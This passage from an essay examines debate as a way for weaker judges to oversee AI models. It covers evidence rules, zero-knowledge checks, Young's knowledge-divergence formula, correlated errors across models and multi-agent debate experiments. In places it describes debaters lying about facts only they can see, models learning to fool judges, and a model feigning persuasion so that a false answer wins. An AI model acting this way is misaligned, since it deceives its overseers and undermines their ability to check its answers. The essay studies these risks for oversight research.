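A rule that requires checkable evidence lets Alice's letter count by itself, but it lets Bob's selected reviews count too. It also excludes true facts that nobody wrote down, such as a shop owner's spoken agreement to drop a feature.

Suppose debaters make 100 private claims, of which 70 are true, and documents support half of the true claims and none of the false ones. Requiring evidence would exclude all 30 false claims but also 35 true ones. This would help the judge only if accepting a false claim is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as missing a true one. But debaters would respond by making fewer undocumented claims and looking harder for evidence, so the rule could work better in practice than this calculation suggests.

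Irving and colleagues proposed in a 2018 paper rewarding a debater that admits ignorance and can show that the ignorance is justified. Without the second condition, a debater could say "I don't know" to any question and win. In their vacation example, Alice argues that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat this argument, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska calls into question.

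The paper gives a more precise example with a long board game. Suppose a debate can last only 100 moves, and Alice says the game will take too long for anyone to tell who would win. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question. Otherwise, Alice has justified her claim of ignorance.

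The same rule could put pressure on a debater with a private fact to prove it. Suppose Alice says that the best destination depends on whether the passport has arrived, and that only Bob can find out. If it has arrived, Bob can defeat her by showing the delivery notice. But if he has no notice, the judge leaves the question open even when Bob is telling the truth, so a traveller who could have gone to Bali may stay at home.

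Alice can use this rule only if she suspects that she is missing something. Bob's statement about the passport alerts her, but three positive hotel reviews may not. Debate also becomes useless if the judge accepts ignorance too readily, because debaters will argue that nothing is certain. Irving and colleagues note that people would notice if Alice admitted ignorance too often, but may not notice if she should have admitted it and Bob failed to point this out.

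A debater can also admit partial ignorance by giving a probability. But Barnes and Christiano found that rewarding only the win can favor overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%, the more confident debater looks better 98% of the time.

Their solution is a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. One such rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. The overconfident debater then gains 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, so on average the honest debater finishes about 0.09 points ahead. But the rule requires somebody to find out whether the claim was true. If only Bob can ever know whether the passport arrived, the judge cannot score the probabilities.

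### Evidence that has to stay secret

Sometimes a debater has good evidence but can't show it to the other side. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that uses an employee's medical records to assess whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know that the conclusion is sound but shouldn't see the records. Checking the conclusion also requires a physician's judgement, which the paper treats as an oracle, an outside source of answers that earlier protocols also used.

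In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Chiesa and colleagues showed that such a proof is not always possible when checking the claim involves an oracle.

Their counterexample uses an enormous table of random bits, with 2ᵐ rows and *m* columns. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is that row's label. Anyone with the label can check the claim by looking up *m* entries. Without it, finding the row is practically impossible, because each row has only a 2⁻ᵐ chance of being all zeros, or about one in 10³⁰ when *m* = 100. The argument then has three steps.

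1. A cheat takes a table with no all-zero row, picks any row, and runs the honest prover's program as if that row were all zeros.
2. If the checker never looks at that row, everything it sees is the same as when the claim is true, so it accepts.
3. To catch the cheat, the checker has to look up the row, which requires its label. When the prover is honest, that label is the secret.

Debate could avoid this only if the second debater helped. If both debaters have the secret, a dishonest one can send it to the judge. If only one has it, the judge could run the honest opponent's program himself and get the same help. The judge and the opponent together therefore count as a single checker, and the impossibility result applies to them as well. An opponent without the secret can save the judge work, but it can't make the check private.

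The theorem assumes that the oracle's answers are random and that the honest opponent needs only a realistic amount of computation. It shows only that some claims can't be checked privately. A physician's answers aren't random, so a private check may be possible in a particular case. But the theorem rules out even a weak kind of privacy, in which the opponent and judge follow the rules and may learn part of the secret but not enough to reconstruct it or find a substitute.

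Privacy becomes possible if the oracle signs its answers. A digital signature lets anyone confirm that an answer is genuine without asking the question again. The debater keeps the signed answers secret and uses an ordinary zero-knowledge proof to show that they support its claim and that every signature is valid. This method doesn't require an opponent, but it does require a standard type of cryptographic function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same output. It also requires a trusted signer, who sees the private questions, signs only genuine answers and keeps the signing key safe.

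If the passport office signed its letters, Alice could prove she had one announcing a delay without revealing the traveller's address. But the proof would cover only the letters she chose to include. A later letter might say that the office had resolved the delay, and Bob couldn't check because he isn't allowed to read the mailbox. The office could prevent such omissions by also signing a statement of how many letters it had sent, so that Alice would have to prove she had included them all.

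## Whether debaters with the same knowledge are worth having

The remedies described so far try to bring the two debaters' knowledge closer together. Young (2026) argues in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* that this removes the reason for having two debaters, because debate between models that know the same things achieves nothing beyond reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In RLAIF, a model learns from an AI system's ratings of its answers. In the version Young considers, a single model criticises its own answers against a written set of principles.

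### Measuring the value of a second model

Young treats every possible answer as a point in a space with many dimensions. A model's knowledge is a flat slice through that space, such as a line or plane, and the model can give only answers in its slice. Young represents the principles as an arrow of length 1, and an answer scores higher the further it lies in the arrow's direction.

Principal angles measure how far two slices tilt away from each other. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one slice and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already used. The models have the same slice if every angle is zero, and nothing in common if every angle is a right angle.

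The advantage of debate then follows in four steps.

1. Model A, the better of the two, can reach a score of *K*, which is the length of the arrow's shadow on A's slice.
2. Model B adds some directions at right angles to everything in A's slice. The arrow's shadow on those has length *e*, which Young calls the private information value.
3. The two shadows are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the combined knowledge scores √(*K*² + *e*²).
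4. The advantage over using A alone is √(*K*² + *e*²) − *K*.

With *K* = 0.6, the advantage is about 0.008 when *e* is 0.1 and about 0.25 when *e* is 0.6, so a sixfold increase in private information raises the advantage about thirtyfold. Two copies of one model have identical slices, so *e* and the advantage are both zero. Irving and colleagues recommended shared weights as an easy way to match the debaters, but Young replies that shared weights make debate pointless.

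### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a judge who scores every answer perfectly. Developers with such a judge could train one model on its scores, and lies would score badly. Debate is meant for judges who make mistakes. Young accepts that real judges are imperfect but considers this irrelevant when the debaters have the same knowledge, because debate and RLAIF would then reach the same result.

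Experiments with weak judges suggest that debaters with the same knowledge can still be useful. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a critic with the same weights as the proposer largely stopped it from learning to fool the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges in three of five pairings did significantly better with a critic that was a copy of the proposer than with consultancy. The copies added nothing to *e*, but they pointed out errors that the judge had missed.

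The formula also assumes, rather than shows, that debate combines what two models know, because Young defines the debate score as the score of their combined knowledge. The derivation doesn't depend on objections or rebuttals, so a cooperative committee would get the same score.

Oddly, this definition can give two nearly identical models almost the largest possible advantage. Suppose each model's slice is a single line and the two lines are one degree apart. Together they span a plane, so the combined score can be 1 even if the arrow is almost at right angles to both lines and each model alone scores less than 0.01.

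In Young's example of "one-sided" knowledge, both models have private information. Each knows one shared direction and one of its own, and the arrow points halfway between the two private directions. Each model scores 0.71 alone, and together they score 1. If only one model had relevant private knowledge, training that model alone would achieve the full score, and the formula would give debate an advantage of zero. The formula therefore gives debate no advantage in the vacation debate where only Bob can read the mailbox, and it doesn't account for the danger that he will lie about the letter.

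The paper also overstates how much a difference in knowledge can help. When all the angles are equal and the arrow points equally towards both models' directions, *e* is *K* times the tangent of half the angle. Half a right angle is 45 degrees, which has a tangent of 1, so *e* never exceeds *K* and the advantage in this case is at most about 0.29. Young wrongly concludes that the advantage grows without limit as the angle approaches a right angle.

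### When the reward for winning discourages sharing

Young also shows that debaters may not combine their knowledge even when they would gain by doing so. In the model, each debater either contributes its best information to a joint answer or argues only for its own position. Its payoff is the value of the answer, plus a bonus if it argues for its own position.

Suppose the answer is worth 1 if both debaters contribute, 0.7 if both argue, and 0.2 if they choose differently. Alice moves first and Bob sees her choice. With a bonus of 0.2 for arguing, both contribute, because Alice gets 1 if she contributes and only 0.9 if she argues. With a bonus of 0.4, Bob would still contribute if Alice did, but she now gets 1.1 by arguing. Bob then argues too, and the answer is worth only 0.7. Cooperation fails once the bonus exceeds 0.3, the difference in value between the answer when both contribute and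 the answer when both argue.

Debate as Irving and colleagues defined it is more adversarial than this game, because it is zero-sum and so the debaters share no payoff. Suppose the best plan is to fly to Lombok, the island next to Bali, and take a ferry to Bali. Only Alice knows about the flight, and only Bob knows about the ferry. If Alice has to argue for Alaska and Bob for a direct flight to Bali, neither has a reason to mention what they know. This conflicts with Young's main formula, which assumes that the debaters combine their knowledge.

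### A false belief that both copies hold

Young's formula may be a poor guide to the benefits of debaters knowing different things, but identical debaters have the same false beliefs, and sharing information with each other can't correct them. Suppose the model learned in training that Bali admits visitors whose passports are valid for three more months, when the rule is six. The traveller's passport expires in four months. Bob says the passport is valid for long enough, and Alice, his copy, agrees.

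Trying again to recall the rule won't help Alice, because she would keep recalling the wrong one. Reading Bob's reasoning won't help either, because he sincerely believes what he says. A web search could correct them both, but neither has a reason to run one. The judge then hears two experts agree and becomes more confident in a false claim. The honesty argument doesn't protect the judge here, because it is about lies, and neither debater is lying.

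Models seem especially bad at noticing their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on checking answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced it itself, even after adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that checkers accepted more wrong solutions when their own answers were more similar to the solver's. Checkers from other model families brought the largest gains.

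Debaters from different companies may still share false beliefs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen at random. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 7 and 2 percentage points, and more accurate models agreed on more of their errors.

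Suppose Bob's model is wrong on 100 questions, and a model from another company gets half of them right. If the two models give the same wrong answer to 60% of the other 50, they share 30 errors. On the remaining 20 questions, the second model can dispute Bob's answer, but its own answer is also wrong. A copy of Bob would share all 100 errors except the few that came from random sampling.

Other tests also found many shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six out of 46 graduate-level science questions that GPT-4.1 and every Claude model tested got wrong. Both tests are small, and the second is exploratory.

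Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose models that fail differently. They measured shared patterns in the texts of 38 models by checking how well a compression program could shrink two models' texts together. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Differences in the texts' meaning had almost no effect on the score. Developers could therefore test models for useful differences instead of relying on company names, though even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

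The judge may also share the false belief. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' answers and found that the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. Carro and colleagues propose panels of different judges, but a panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

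Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models improved most on tasks where the two models made different mistakes, which suggests they learned something from the weaker models. Young presents the formula as an explanation of these findings, but Goel and colleagues didn't test debate and suggested it for future work.

### Finding better answers and exposing lies

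Most experiments that mix models in debate measure whether the group reaches a better answer. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, separates this purpose from oversight, where a judge uses the arguments to assess answers it may be unable to check alone. A method that fails at one purpose can still work for the other.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether differences between agents improve a group's answers, using 23 small open models on arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense questions. When three copies of a model debated for three rounds, their majority answer averaged 84.4% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. When each team combined three different models, debate scored 88.4% and a vote among the same models scored 89.4%.

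The researchers also tried to make copies differ by giving them personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, but this lowered accuracy. The drop was largest with three nearly identical personas, at 4 to 7 points on the tasks where the models had room to improve, and smaller with more varied ones. A persona changes how a copy approaches a question but gives it no new facts, so it is a poor substitute for a different model.

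When most of a team began with the wrong answer, discussion corrected it 63.7% of the time in mixed teams and 42.9% in teams of copies. This advantage of mixed teams matters for oversight, but voting still did slightly better overall because independent answers also avoided many of the errors.

But a vote can't replace debate as a defence against lies. Voting works when most of the answers are right and nobody is trying to deceive. If training has taught a model to give a convincing false answer, nine samples from it may all contain the same falsehood. Ferreira and colleagues scored cooperative agents' answers against a key. They showed that debate is an inefficient way to improve such answers, but did not test whether it would expose a liar.

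Qian studied whether agents disagree with each other at all. Pairs of models discussed 50 opinion questions, sometimes with instructions to test each other's positions and avoid easy agreement. Under those instructions, copies of GPT-5.6 Terra reported leaning towards disagreement in 12% of replies, compared with 23% for different models from the same family and 44% for models from three developers. Very few replies expressed strong disagreement.

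In every arrangement, more than 92% of the models' final choices matched their initial ones. This matters less in oversight than in a group trying to improve its answers, because the judge makes the decision and the debaters only need to raise good objections. Different models objected more often than copies of the same model did. Since the questions had no right answers, the study can't show whether those objections were sound. A debater trained to win might object often even to its own copy.

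More objections can also mean more false ones, which a weak judge would have to identify. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared a review by another model with a review by the same model in a fresh session. The strongest outside reviewer found 58% of factual errors and 53% of inconsistencies, while the same model found 48% and 37%. On code, however, only 36% of the problems an outside GPT reviewer reported were real, compared with 47% for the same model.

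### What a different opponent adds and takes away

Suppose two copies of model A are set to debate 100 questions, each of which depends on one fact, and model B replaces one of the copies. A and B each know 80 of these facts, and both know 70 of them.

| Who knows the deciding fact | Two copies of A | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters | 80 | 70 |
| Only one debater | 0 | 20 |
| Neither debater | 20 | 10 |

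Replacing one copy of A with B adds ten new facts to the debates, but those facts are private to B, and ten facts that both copies of A knew are now private to A. If the honest debater has the private fact and can prove it, the judge learns something that two copies could not have revealed. But a dishonest debater can lie about a private fact, and the opponent can't contest the lie.

Suppose each side is equally likely to be the honest one. The honest debater then has the private fact in ten of the 20 debates, and the liar has it in the other ten. With two copies of A, the honest debater would know the fact in 80 debates. With A against B, it also knows the fact in 80, made up of 70 where the fact is shared and ten where it is private. In this symmetrical case, giving the debaters different knowledge doesn't by itself make the honest one better informed.

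The gain has to come from sharing the private facts. If the debaters exchange them before the argument begins, both know 90 facts and ten remain unknown, whereas the same exchange between copies would leave 20 unknown. Different models are therefore most useful when developers can make them disclose what they know.

### Different models with the same evidence

Developers could pair two different models but give them the same documents, tool results and search records. Bob then couldn't exploit a mailbox that Alice can't read, and Alice's different training might still let her notice that he has the passport rule wrong. If she remembered the six-month rule, she could search for the official page, and the software would immediately show it to both sides.

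Two different models would still have some private knowledge, because one may have learned a fact in training that the other did not. The judge would therefore still need a rule for claims that only one side can check. Without shared weights, one debater may also be more persuasive than the other, and each would be worse at predicting the other's answers or interpreting its activations.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the debaters' goal instead. Two models work together to find the crux, which is the claim their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, a model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer.

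The researchers compared this method with debate on difficult multiple-choice questions from science and other academic fields. They kept only the questions that exactly one of the two models initially answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B were the judges. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
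| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge reads separate arguments from each model | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger model alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Young expects the largest advantage from debate between different models, but in this experiment it did no better than picking one of the two models' answers at random, and worse than showing the judge the models' separate arguments. The judges were very weak, and the models had no training in debate. With two stronger judges, debate beat disagreement resolution by about 3 to 4 points. The experiment didn't include debates between copies of the same model, so it can't show whether the difference between the models helped or hurt.

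Disagreement resolution did better than debate on average, but not as well as using the stronger model's answer. The judge contributed little, accepting the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. In every case, one of the models had started with the right answer, so the result also means that the model that was right gave up its answer in roughly a third or more of cases. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap".

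The method relies on both models being honest. A model that wanted a false answer to win could pretend to be persuaded by weak objections to the truth, or persuade its partner with a private fact that nobody could check. Jiang and colleagues state that their method is as vulnerable to dishonest models as debate is. Their choice of questions also excluded every case where both models started with a wrong answer, so their results can't show how often different models share a false belief.

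Developers could combine cooperation with debate. Two different models would write shared notes before learning their sides, as with the recall notes for two copies, and then argue for opposing answers. A model that already favoured one answer might still leave facts out, but assigning sides later would remove the incentive to hide facts because they help the opponent. The debate would still give one model a reason to challenge an answer both had agreed on.
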